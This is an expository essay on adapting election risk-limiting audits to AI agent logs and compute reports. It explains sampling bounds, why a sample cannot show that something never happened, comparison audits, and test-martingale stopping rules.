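# Risk-limiting audits for AI logs and compute reports: what a random sample can certify, and under what conditions

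## Risk-limiting audits in elections and their possible use on AI records

A risk-limiting audit checks a reported election result against the paper ballots. Auditors draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never gets strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. Officials set in advance the maximum acceptable chance that a wrong result will stand. When the margin is comfortable, auditors can often stay within that limit by reading a small fraction of the ballots.

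AI developers also make statements about collections of records too large for anyone to read through. A developer may state that its agents (programs in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files or placing orders) rarely broke the rules it set for them, or that it used a certain amount of computing power over a year. An outsider who doubts the statement is in roughly the position of a losing candidate who doubts a total that somebody else computed from a large number of ballots. Some of the election method carries over to AI records, but several parts of the procedure have no obvious counterpart. There is also no public example of a regulator or laboratory running a full risk-limiting audit on a developer's logs.

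### The procedure, step by step

The audit needs paper ballots that people can trust. Voters mark their ballots, or check ballots that a machine has marked for them, and scanners count the votes. Officials then have to keep the paper safe with seals, locks and a record of who handled it. They also draw up a manifest, a trusted list of how many ballots exist and where each one is. Auditors need the manifest to pick ballots at random, because it tells them where to find, for example, ballot number 10,233.

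Next, officials choose the risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of the audit confirming a wrong outcome. They publish the machine results before anyone draws the sample, because a cheat who knew which ballots would be sampled could leave those alone and alter the rest. The draw can use simple tools. Auditors rolled ten-sided dice for the first audit of this kind, as Hall, Miratrix and colleagues report in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009).

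Then the auditors fetch the chosen ballots and read them. How many they must read depends on the voting system. Some systems export their own reading of every ballot, called a "cast vote record", so auditors can compare each sampled paper ballot with the machine's reading of it. Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018), in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*, call this ballot-level comparison the most efficient approach available. With older systems, auditors can only check whether the sampled ballots favor the reported winner clearly enough, which requires a larger sample.

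As results come in, the auditors calculate how strong the evidence is and use a stopping rule, fixed before the first draw, to decide whether they may stop. Many such rules use a test martingale, a running score that does not grow on average if the reported outcome is wrong. If the evidence is too weak, the auditors draw more ballots, continuing to a full count if necessary.

### What the definition requires

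Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, give the formal definition. An audit has risk limit α if it meets two conditions:

1. If the reported outcome is wrong, the audit leads to its correction with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The audit never indicates a need to change a reported outcome that is correct.

"Outcome" here means the set of winners, so an audit can correctly confirm the outcome even if the vote totals are off by hundreds.

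The same authors give a trivial example in which officials count every ballot by hand with probability 1 − α and otherwise do nothing. For a risk limit of 5%, officials could roll a twenty-sided die, do nothing on a 1, and do a full hand count on any other number. This procedure has a 95% chance of correcting the result if the reported winner lost, and it never changes a correct result, so it meets both conditions for a risk-limiting audit.

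The die example shows how little the definition requires in any single case. When the die lands on 1, the officials confirm a result without looking at any ballots, and they are still within their risk limit. The limit describes the procedure over its random draws. It does not mean that this particular winner is 95% likely to be right. Hall and colleagues criticize a draft US federal bill on this point. The bill required "at least a 95 percent chance" of agreement with a recount, but the outcome either matches a recount or it doesn't, and the only probability is in the sampling. The definition also doesn't require an audit to save labor. Real methods hold the same limit as the die with far less counting when the outcome is right.

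What the definition does need is a full count that can actually happen. Take that away from the die-rolling audit and nothing remains.

Bernhard and colleagues define the "correct" outcome as the one a full hand tally of the paper would show. If someone swapped a box of ballots before the audit, the tally of the swapped paper would still be "correct", and the audit would confirm it. Before the sampling, a separate compliance audit must therefore also check that the paper trail is complete and intact enough to show who won. Election specialists treat this check as a precondition, and for AI records it may take most of the effort.

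### How it replaced the fixed percentage

Older audits generally checked a fixed share of the votes. When Hall and colleagues wrote in 2009, California had hand-counted 1% of precincts for almost 45 years, and 25 states required some kind of hand tally. None of those laws limited the risk of certifying a wrong outcome. A fixed share ignores the margin, so officials count more than they need to in a landslide and too little in a close race. Most of the laws also didn't provide for expanding the audit, even when it found large errors.

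Auditors do better to ask whether a wrong outcome would probably have produced more error than the sample contained. Hall and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the question auditors used to ask instead, which was how big a sample would give a good chance of finding at least one error if the outcome were wrong. That question works if errors never happen innocently, but hand-marked paper always produces some innocent errors because a person and a scanner will occasionally read a smudged oval differently. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from finding one mismatch.

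In April 2024, India's Supreme Court refused to order a full check of the paper slips from voting machines and kept the existing check of five machines per segment, however close the race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the ruling and proposes replacing this fixed check with a risk-limiting audit, which examines more slips when the race is closer.

The statistician Philip Stark developed the first risk-limiting methods and published them in 2008. That year he and his colleagues tried them in four California contests, two in Marin County and one each in Yolo and Santa Cruz, all with a lenient risk limit of 25%. The first was a school tax vote in Marin with nine precincts and a thin margin. The auditors drew six of the eight main batches of polling-place ballots and six of eight for mail ballots. If a single batch had contained enough error to change the outcome,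 a draw of six would have missed it with probability 2/8, which matches the 25% limit. That audit covered 74% of the ballots. In the county-wide Marin contest, which had a margin of 19%, the auditors needed to check only 3%. Under California's 1% rule, they would have checked one precinct in the first contest and about two in the second.

A 2009 Colorado law set a 2014 deadline for statewide risk-limiting audits, but the state did not hold its first coordinated round until November 2017. Lindeman and colleagues note that those audits covered only contests within a single county, because the software treated every contest as if it were confined to one county and there was no efficient method for combining old and new voting machines.

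### The AI records in question

One of the two kinds of record that matter here is the log of what a model or agent did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes current logs as typically holding inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to outside tools, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs record too little for high-risk work, since many serious failures come from muddled delegation or oversight between people and machines, which a list of system events does not capture.

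The other is the compute report, a statement of how much computing power a developer used and for what. Usage can be measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, and each record in the report might be one computing job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center operator adds up its declared and verified uses and compares the sum with everything its chips could have done. Any difference might be hidden work. Even an honest report can mislead. A training run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips, because chips often redo calculations to save memory. The claim therefore has to specify whether repeated calculations count.

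The main law requiring AI logs is the European Union's AI Act; compute reports fall under separate rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system after sale and monitor its operation. Deployers of these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and the Act sets the same minimum for providers.

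None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The earlier date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

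These rules will be of limited use to an auditor when they take effect. They cover high-risk systems, and many agents will fall outside that class. Article 12 requires systems to be able to record relevant events, but it does not require a manifest, which is a trusted count of all events. Because the minimum retention period is six months, an auditor who arrives in month seven may find that the logs have been lawfully deleted. The Omnibus may be more useful, because it lets the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, appoint independent auditors and order operators within its remit to retain data. These powers could provide a legal basis for a sampling audit, although the provision does not prescribe one.

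### A worked case, and where the parallel breaks

Suppose a developer logs 10 million agent actions in a month and claims that fewer than 1% of them broke its policy. The tolerance, meaning the share of error the claim allows, is just under 1%, so the claim is false if 100,000 or more of the actions broke the policy. An auditor sets a risk limit of 5%, which means that if the claim is false, the auditor must have at most a 5% chance of certifying it. A random sample of about 300 records would seem to be enough, if none of them is a violation.

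The table sets the parts of an election audit beside what an auditor would have to use in their place.

| Election | Agent log | Compute report | State of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ballot that the voter has seen | Entry for one agent action | Entry for one computing job | Weak: the developer's own system writes the entry |
| Manifest | Trusted count of all actions, with the location of each entry | Trusted list of chips and their available hours | Missing for most logs; more feasible for chips, which an inspector can count |
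| Machine's reading of each ballot | Developer's own label, "complied" or "broke policy" | Declared size and purpose of each job | Present only if the developer keeps it item by item |
| Reported outcome | "Fewer than 1% of actions broke the policy" | "We used this many chip-hours" | Good, once the wording is exact |
| Hand reading | A person or model judges the action | Someone repeats all or part of the computation | Weak: judges disagree, and repeated runs can differ slightly |
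| Full count | Judging every action | Rechecking every job | Weak: very costly, and no help with activity that left no record |
| Compliance audit | Test that the log is complete and unaltered | Test that the report covers every chip | Missing: no settled procedure |

The top row is the most serious, I would say, of the weaknesses in ordinary logs, because everything below it depends on the record.

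The difference in the first row is the most serious. A paper ballot is authoritative because the voter sees it before it goes into the box, but no one in a comparable position checks the record when an AI agent acts. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the evidence in audits of AI agents usually comes from the system under audit. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An ordinary log under the provider's control gets a 1, because the agent cannot alter it but the provider can. A developer can provide stronger evidence by publishing a commitment, a short cryptographic value that exposes later edits. But they caution that "Integrity is not coverage", meaning that a record can be impossible to forge and still describe only part of what happened.

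Election officials can use other records to check whether ballots are missing from the count. Colorado's voter registration system also tracks who voted, so officials can compare the number of ballots with the number of voters. When a voting system's database in Humboldt County, California, silently dropped 197 ballots, the paper ballots were still available for comparison. An AI agent's action that never reached the log may leave no other trace.

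The hand reading is also less reliable, because two people who would nearly always agree on a ballot may well disagree on whether an agent's email broke a policy about misleading customers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more mechanical check, which compares a model's logged output with what a trusted copy of the model predicts from the same random seed, allowing for small numerical differences between honest runs. This can reveal whether the provider ran the model correctly, but someone still has to judge whether the output complied with the policy.

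A full count of 10 million actions, at one minute each, would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. A model could read them all, but the result would then depend on the model's judgment, which could be wrong. An election must produce a winner, but nobody has to certify a developer's claim, so an auditor who runs out of money can refuse to certify it. The 5% limit on the chance of certifying a false claim still holds, but a refusal doesn't correct the claim because it doesn't reveal the true violation rate.

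### What people have tried so far

The nearest thing to a risk-limiting audit of AI concerns test scores. *GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) compares agents that each pass or fail a set of tasks, and the agent with the most passes wins. To avoid running every agent on every task in full, it first runs them all for a limited number of steps. This gives a provisional winner, equivalent to the reported outcome of an election. The audit then draws agent-task pairs at random, runs those in full, and stops once the evidence rules out every rival at a 5% risk limit. If the evidence stays weak, it completes the remaining pairs that could affect the result. With the short runs capped at 40 steps, and on a coding test called EvalPlus, this saved 54% to 87% of the full-run work. Lower caps cut the saving to as little as 6.6%.

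The shortcut has to predict the results of the full run. When Panda tried switching off the model's written reasoning instead of capping its steps, 11 of 13 head-to-head task results flipped. More importantly, a benchmark evaluator lays out the grid, knows how many cells it has, and can run any of them on demand, none of which is possible with a developer's log.

Financial records are closer in structure to a compute report. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate, to a chosen accuracy and confidence, what fraction of the money in a list of transactions is misstated. Weighted sampling matters because one large transaction can contain more error than a thousand small ones, and computing jobs also vary in size this way.

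Other work applies the same statistics to different questions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets an auditor choose each new test based on earlier ones and still control the error rate, sometimes reaching a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. The method assesses how a model behaves under testing, not what it did in the past. *Bounded Loops* (2026) uses an agent's log to give a range for the average chance of a wrong acceptance across the recorded attempts, and the range stays valid whenever the reader chooses to stop. According to the paper, the range describes the attempts in the log and does not forecast future ones.

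Methods for verifying compute use are mostly still designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a "Verifier" who checks, at a chosen frequency, whether a company or government can account for all its large-scale computing as permitted activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses re-running some of the chips' computations. Either method could supply the item-by-item check that a risk-limiting audit of compute would need, if an outsider could first establish how many chips there were.

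## What a random sample can and cannot certify

In the worked case, the auditor has a log of 10 million agent actions and a claim that fewer than 1% of them broke the developer's policy. A random sample of about 300 records, all clean, is enough to certify that claim at a 5% risk limit, and would still be enough if the log were ten times as long. But even 3,000 clean records would provide almost no support for a claim that no agent ever deleted a customer's files.

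### Turning a claim into an average

A random sample works well for estimating averages, so the auditor needs a claim about the average of a fixed, finite list of numbers, with one number per item. Claims about shares and totals also fit, because a share is an average of ones and zeros, and a total is an average multiplied by the number of items.

Election auditors make such a list by giving every ballot a number. Suppose Alice reportedly beat Bob. A ballot for Alice gets 1, a ballot for Bob gets 0, and a ballot with no valid vote gets 1/2. If 50 people voted for Alice, 40 voted for Bob and 10 left the ballot blank, the average is 0.55. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses this encoding because Alice won exactly when the average over all ballots is above 1/2. The auditors try to rule out an average of 1/2 or less, and confirm the result if they succeed.

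The developer's claim that "fewer than 1% broke the policy" means the same as "more than 99% complied", so it is like an election in which one side needs more than 99% of the vote. For a required share f, Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, gives each vote for the candidate the value 1/(2f) and each vote for anyone else 0. With f = 0.99, an action that complied gets about 0.505 and a violation gets 0. If exactly 99% of the actions complied, the average is exactly 1/2, so the claim is true only if the average is above 1/2. A log entry that records no action, such as a routine status message, can get 1/2, like a blank ballot, so that it counts neither way.

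*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to convert any claim that a weighted sum of totals is above zero into a claim that an average is above 1/2. Suppose a developer claims that its agents deleted more than three files with permission for every file they deleted without it. The auditor assigns 1 to each deletion with permission, −3 to each deletion without it, and 0 to every other action. The claim is true if these numbers add up to more than zero. Adding 3 to each number and dividing by 6 turns them into 2/3, 0 and 1/2, and the claim becomes that the average over all actions is above 1/2.

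The numbers must have a known upper limit. Without one, Stark notes, a single extreme value could make the claim false, and only a prohibitively large sample could rule that out. This matters little for a log in which each action either complied or didn't. In compute reports, however, one job can be thousands of times larger than another, so the limit matters a lot and auditors may prefer weighted sampling.

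An auditor can test several claims on one sample, each at a 5% risk limit, without correcting for multiple tests, as long as the certificate requires every claim to pass. If one of the claims is false, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that they all pass is also at most 5%. But if each claim gets its own certificate, a developer with 20 false claims about 20 policies could expect to get about one of them certified.

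Some claims cannot be certified by a random sample because there is no list of items to draw from. "Our safeguards reduced harm" is about a cause, and "next month's agents will comply" is about actions that nobody has logged yet. Even when a claim can be audited, the certificate covers only its exact wording, just as an election audit confirms the winner but not the vote totals. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (Karov and Naor, 2023) applies the idea to the census. Its method compares the census with a second survey of random households to check whether each region got the right number of parliamentary seats, but it does not certify the exact population figures. Similarly, if a developer reports a violation rate of 0.3% and passes an audit of "fewer than 1%", the audit certifies only that the rate is below 1%.

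### The chance of finding a bad record

Suppose a share p of the records are bad. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one bad record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the developer's claim is false, p is at least 1%. The chance that 299 draws are all clean is then at most 0.99^299, or 4.95%, just under the risk limit. With 298 draws it is 5.004%, so 299 is the smallest sample that meets the limit. The same number appears in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a language model reads every event in a very long input correctly. A flawless run of 299 inputs supports a success rate of 99% by a margin of only 0.000031.

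The number of random checks needed to detect a given rate of misreporting does not depend on the number of records in the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for network taps on a data center in which 3,200 random checks detect misreporting of 0.1% with a probability of about 96%, however much traffic there is. The same principle applies to election audits. In 2008 California cast 13.7 million ballots for president, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark (2012) calculate that an audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed his win in the state by checking roughly 97 ballots.

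Auditors usually don't want to check the same record twice, so they draw without replacement. If V of the N records are bad, the chance that k draws all miss them is

(N − V)/N × (N − V − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − V − k + 1)/(N − k + 1).

Removing a clean record from the pool makes the next draw slightly more likely to find a bad one. This effect is too small to matter in a log of 10 million records, so the auditor still needs to sample 299 to support the claim that fewer than 1% are bad. For the same claim, the auditor needs only 258 records from a log of 1,000 and 95 from a log of 100.

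All the randomness comes from the auditor's draw, so the formula holds even if the violations are concentrated in one night or under one customer. It fails if the auditor reads the first 299 records, or 299 that the developer picked.

### Why a sample can't show that something never happened

Suppose exactly one of the 10 million records is bad. A random sample of 3,200 has a 0.032% chance (3,200 / 10 million) of including it. The table shows how quickly a sample loses power as bad records get rarer. The middle column gives the number of records an auditor must check, and find clean, to certify at a 5% risk limit that there are fewer bad records than the first column shows.

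| Bad records among 10 million | Clean records needed | Chance that 3,200 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | 299 | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | About 3,000 | 96% |
| 1,000 | About 29,900 | 27% |
| 100 | About 295,000 | 3.1% |
| 10 | About 2.6 million | 0.32% |
| 1 | 9.5 million | 0.032% |

A claim that something never happened is false if it happened once, so the last row applies. The auditor would have to read 95% of the log, so sampling would save little work over reading all of it.

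For small rates, n clean checks support the claim that the rate is at most about 3/n, at a 5% risk limit. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to calculate that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion clean runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites engineering work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

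*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean test result is weak evidence when harm is rare. If an evaluator initially thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 test prompts without a harmful response lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. For even rarer harms, Kaur recommends that the field look for a different kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

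One option is to shrink the list of actions to check. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if a proof rules out failure everywhere except in a share w of cases, the auditor needs only a fraction w of the original sample. Suppose that an agent can delete customer files only with a special permission, and that 20,000 of the 10 million actions had it. If the auditor can confirm that the permission system prevented all the other actions from deleting customer files, reading the 20,000 at a minute each takes about 333 hours, compared with 167,000 for the whole log. If a program can recognize the event, such as a particular delete command, the auditor can search every record instead of sampling.

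Developers often report zeros, which need careful reading. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several developers and finds that they count different things. A figure from OpenAI covers repeated attempts at one task, while a figure from Anthropic counts challenges, each attempted 30 times. A "0%" with no denominator may not mean zero events. In the 10-million-action log, 40,000 violations would be a rate of 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

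### Finding an error and bounding the error rate

The detection formula gives the chance of finding at least one bad record. But the developer's claim allows some bad records, so finding one does not refute it.

An auditor who draws 299 records and accepts no violations will refuse to certify an honest developer about 26% of the time if the developer's true violation rate is 0.1%, a tenth of what the claim allows. At a true rate of 0.5%, which also satisfies the claim, the auditor will refuse about 78% of the time. The risk limit protects only against false certificates, so honest developers need a larger sample that allows some violations. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, supporting a 99% success rate with one failure allowed takes 473 trials. With that design, the auditor would refuse the developer with the 0.1% rate only about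 8% of the time.

The auditor has to choose between the two designs before drawing the sample. An auditor who plans a sample of 299 and extends it to 473 after finding a violation gives a false claim two chances to pass. Auditors who want to look at results as they come in need a different kind of stopping rule.

If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 3,200 records will contain at least one violation 96% of the time, and about three on average. An auditor who treats any violation as a failure will therefore nearly always reject this developer, even though its rate is well within a 1% limit. If the auditor instead uses the sample to bound the rate, three violations put it below about 0.24% with 95% confidence, which easily supports the claim that fewer than 1% of records are violations.

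A clean sample may also be too weak to certify a benchmark's winner. Panda's benchmark audit saves work by skipping agent-task pairs whose results the short runs should already have settled, and it includes an optional random check of the skipped pairs. In tests where 2% of the skipped results were wrong, checking 150 pairs detected errors 94% of the time. But a check that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the number of wrong results, and in a close contest even a few could change the winner. Panda therefore warns that the check cannot certify the winner by itself. The evaluator must either assume that no skipped results are wrong or widen every agent's range of possible scores to allow for the largest number of wrong results that could remain.

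### What the 5% means

The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will issue a certificate if the claim is false. Lindeman and Stark warn against reading it as the chance that the final result is wrong. With a 5% risk limit, if every developer who applied for an audit were making a false claim, up to 5% of them would get certificates, and all of those certificates would be wrong.

The auditor needs a prior opinion to calculate the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the auditor thinks the violation rate is either 1%, which makes the claim false, or 0.5%, which makes it true, and considers the two equally likely. A sample of 299 has a 4.95% chance of being clean if the rate is 1% and a 22.3% chance if it is 0.5%. After a clean sample, the auditor should put the probability that the claim is false at about 18%. An auditor who started out 90% sure that the claim was false should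 still put it at about 67%. Both auditors have correctly applied a 5% risk limit. Kaur calculates that it would take 458 clean trials to shift the odds between these two rates by a factor of ten. Some election researchers have developed Bayesian audits, which begin from a stated prior opinion; *A New Statistical Audit for Real Elections* credits one version to Ronald Rivest. A risk limit doesn't require a prior opinion, which is useful when a developer and a regulator would never agree on one.

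A confidence level applies to an estimate. After 299 clean records, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.997%. The 95% means that the method gives a bound above the true rate in at least 95% of samples. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that an auditor who certifies a claim only when the entire 95% confidence range satisfies it has a risk limit of 5%. With one violation in 299 records, the auditor can't certify "fewer than 1%" but can still report that the rate is probably below about 1.6%.

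Cankaya and colleagues use "confidence" in another sense, to mean the 96% chance of detecting misreporting if the misreporting rate is exactly 0.1%.

### When the developer's own labels help

So far the auditor has read the sampled records without help from the developer, a method election specialists call polling. In a comparison audit, the developer first labels every record as "complied" or "broke policy", and the auditor tests the labels. Stark (2022) explains in *ALPHA* that both methods can use the same statistical test and differ only in the number assigned to each record. In polling, that number depends on what the auditor reads. In a comparison audit, it also depends on how far the developer's label was from what the auditor found.

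That small change can save a lot of work. Lindeman and Stark give the following expected sample sizes for polling at a 10% risk limit. The comparison figures come from their rule of 4.8 divided by the margin, which applies when the sample contains no errors.

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots, polling | Ballots, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 55% | 10% | 480 | 48 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,860 | 120 |

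In a close contest, polled ballots are a nearly even mix of ones and zeros, and the average of k of them has a random error proportional to 1/√k. That error has to be smaller than the margin μ before the auditor can tell who is ahead, so k has to grow like 1/μ². In a comparison audit with accurate labels, every sampled ballot matches its label, and the auditor only has to rule out enough wrong labels to change the winner. Switching a vote from Alice to Bob moves the margin by two votes, so wrong labels on a share μ/2 of the ballots are enough, and by the detection formula the sample grows like 1/μ. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) gives the full scaling as log(1/α)/μ² for polling and log(1/α)/μ for comparison, where α is the risk limit, so halving the margin quadruples the sample for polling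 and doubles it for comparison.

The agent log is not a close contest in this sense, because nearly all of its records should be clean. If the developer labels every action "complied", the labels add nothing, and the auditor needs about 300 records with or without them. The labels start to help when the violation rate is close to the limit. Suppose the developer flags 80,000 violations, or 0.8% of the log. An auditor who ignores the labels must distinguish 0.8% from the 1% limit, which takes roughly 14,000 records on average with the usual sequential test. An auditor who uses the labels can reason that the claim is false only if at least 20,000 more violations (0.2% of the log) are labeled "complied". *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits that count mismatches between labels and readings. With a margin of 0.2%, 100,000 records and no mismatches, the average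 sample was 1,626 records.

But the labels have to be very accurate. When one label in 1,000 was wrong, the average rose to 12,654, and most of the saving was gone. When the mismatch rate equaled or exceeded the margin, the audits usually ended in a full count or close to one. This method counts every mismatch against the developer's claim, even when the developer flagged an action that was actually fine. An audit that accounts for the direction of each error can stop sooner, but the auditor's own readings have to be reliable enough to tell the two directions apart.

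Before drawing the sample, the auditor should add up the labels. If they show 80,000 violations and the published report gives 50,000, the totals conflict and the audit can't go ahead. The developer must also finalize the labels before the draw, just as election officials publish the machine results first.

Totals for groups such as product lines can still help when a developer has no labels for single records. Stark, in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, gives each item in a group the group's average as a stand-in label. In his example of 20,000 ballot cards with a 5% margin and a 5% risk limit, polling takes about 2,300 cards, and comparison with a label for every card takes about 125. With real labels for half the cards and precinct averages for the rest, the audit takes about 800 cards if the precincts split 90 to 10, and about 170 if they split 99 to 1. Group totals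 would therefore save the auditor much more work if nearly all of a developer's violations came from one product than if they were spread evenly.

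## When the auditor may stop sampling

If an auditor finds one violation in 299 records and then extends the sample to 473 because that size allows one violation, a false claim gets a second chance to pass. If exactly 1% of the agent actions broke the developer's policy, the claim of "fewer than 1%" is false, but it has a 4.95% chance of passing at 299 records. Extending the sample to 473 adds 2.6 percentage points, for a total of about 7.6%. Extending it again to 628, with two violations allowed, raises the total to 9.3%. Each of the three tests meets the limit only if the auditor uses it alone.

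Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it is complete. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, testing at the usual 5% level carries a false-positive risk of 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. A researcher who never stops looking is certain to get a false positive eventually. The risk rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, five of which would give 23%, because, as *Sequential Analysis* explains, each look reuses the data from earlier ones.

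One remedy is to plan the looks and make each test stricter. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives an example in which ten looks raise the risk from 5% to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. McPherson insisted that researchers write the number and timing of the looks into the trial's protocol. *Minerva* presents a method for election auditors who draw many ballots in each round. According to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), which offers a more flexible round-by-round method, the proof that Minerva limits the risk likewise assumes that auditors fix the schedule of rounds before drawing any ballots.

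People who test language models often have no set schedule for checking their results. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that an ordinary confidence interval can lose its validity when evaluators keep updating it to decide whether to stop. An auditor who wants to decide when to stop this way needs a test that stays valid every time they check the results.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

A test martingale lets the auditor check the evidence after each record. Stark describes it as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and never borrows. Before each draw, the gambler bets that the next record will be clean, at odds that would be fair if 1% of the records were violations. If the claim that fewer than 1% are violations is false, the bets are fair or worse, and the gambler is unlikely to get rich. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the claim is true.

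To write this down, give each action that complied the value 1 and each violation the value 0. The claim is false if the average over the log is 0.99 or less. Call that limit μ, let N be the number of records, and let Xᵢ be the value of the i-th record drawn. For draws without replacement, Waudby-Smith and colleagues define the wealth after t draws as

Mₜ = [1 + λ₁(X₁ − C₁)] × [1 + λ₂(X₂ − C₂)] × … × [1 + λₜ(Xₜ − Cₜ)],

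where

Cᵢ = (Nμ − X₁ − X₂ − … − Xᵢ₋₁) / (N − i + 1).

Cᵢ is the average the remaining records would have just before draw i if the whole log averaged μ. In a log of 10 million records, Cᵢ barely changes and is 0.9899997 after 298 clean records. In a log of 1,000, it would fall to about 0.987 after 250 clean records, because all ten violations would have to be among the remaining 750.

The auditor sets the size of the bet, λᵢ, anywhere from 0 to 1/Cᵢ, and may base it on earlier draws but not on the record the bet is about.

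If the average is exactly μ, the expected value of Xᵢ given the earlier draws is Cᵢ. Each factor then averages 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. If the violation rate is above 1%, the factors average less than 1. The upper limit on λᵢ keeps the wealth from dropping below zero.

These properties are enough to limit the risk. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, states that if the claim is false, then

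P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

Suppose the claim is false, and the auditor certifies it as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α and bets nothing after that. Let W be the wealth after all the records have been drawn. A bet of zero has a factor of 1, so W is still a product of factors that average at most 1, and its own average is at most 1. W is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the auditor certifies, so its average is also at least (1/α) × P(certify). Therefore P(certify) ≤ α.

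With a 5% risk limit, the auditor certifies when the wealth reaches 20. At most one gambler in 20 can turn $1 into $20 on fair bets, because if more could, gamblers as a group would make money and the bets would not be fair.

The proof does not depend on how many times the auditor checks the wealth, so the auditor can check it after every record, or pause for a week and then resume. Waudby-Smith and colleagues add that an auditor who has reached the threshold can keep sampling for extra assurance without raising the risk.

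### How much to bet

With the largest allowed bet, about 1.01, each clean record multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99. The wealth reaches 20 after 299 clean records, the same number a fixed sample requires. But a single violation multiplies the wealth by zero, and it stays at zero however many clean records follow.

With a bet of 0.5, a clean record multiplies the wealth by 1.005 and a violation multiplies it by 0.505. The auditor can stop after 601 records if none is a violation, and each violation requires about 137 more clean records. The table compares these bets with one of 0.91 when the developer's claim is true.

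| Bet size | Records needed if all are clean | Extra clean records per violation | Average sample if the true rate is 0.1% | Average sample if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (largest) | 299 | No number is enough | Fails 26% of the time | Fails 78% of the time |
| 0.91 | 332 | About 254 | About 445 | Wealth shrinks in the long run |
| 0.5 | 601 | About 137 | About 700 | About 1,940 |

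A bet of 0.91 makes the wealth grow fastest if the true violation rate is 0.1%. If the rate is 0.5%, the same bet shrinks the wealth in the long run even though the claim is true, because the 199 or so clean records between violations multiply the wealth by about 6, and then a violation divides it by about 10. A bet of 0.5 is close to ideal for a rate of 0.5%, but if the developer's rate is 0.1%, the auditor has to check about 250 more records than necessary.

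The Kelly criterion, which chooses the bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, is better than choosing the bet with the highest expected wealth after the next draw. Stark shows that whenever the claim is true, the second rule leads the gambler to make the largest bet, and the first violation then ruins him.

An auditor who has no idea of the true rate can split the stake between two bets. The average of two fair wagers is also fair, so the proof still holds. With half the stake on the largest bet and half on 0.5, a clean sample takes 352 records, compared with 299 if the whole stake is on the largest bet. If a violation turns up before then, the auditor needs 877 clean records, compared with 738 if the whole stake is on 0.5. The extra records seem reasonable, because a violation would wipe out a stake placed entirely on the largest bet.

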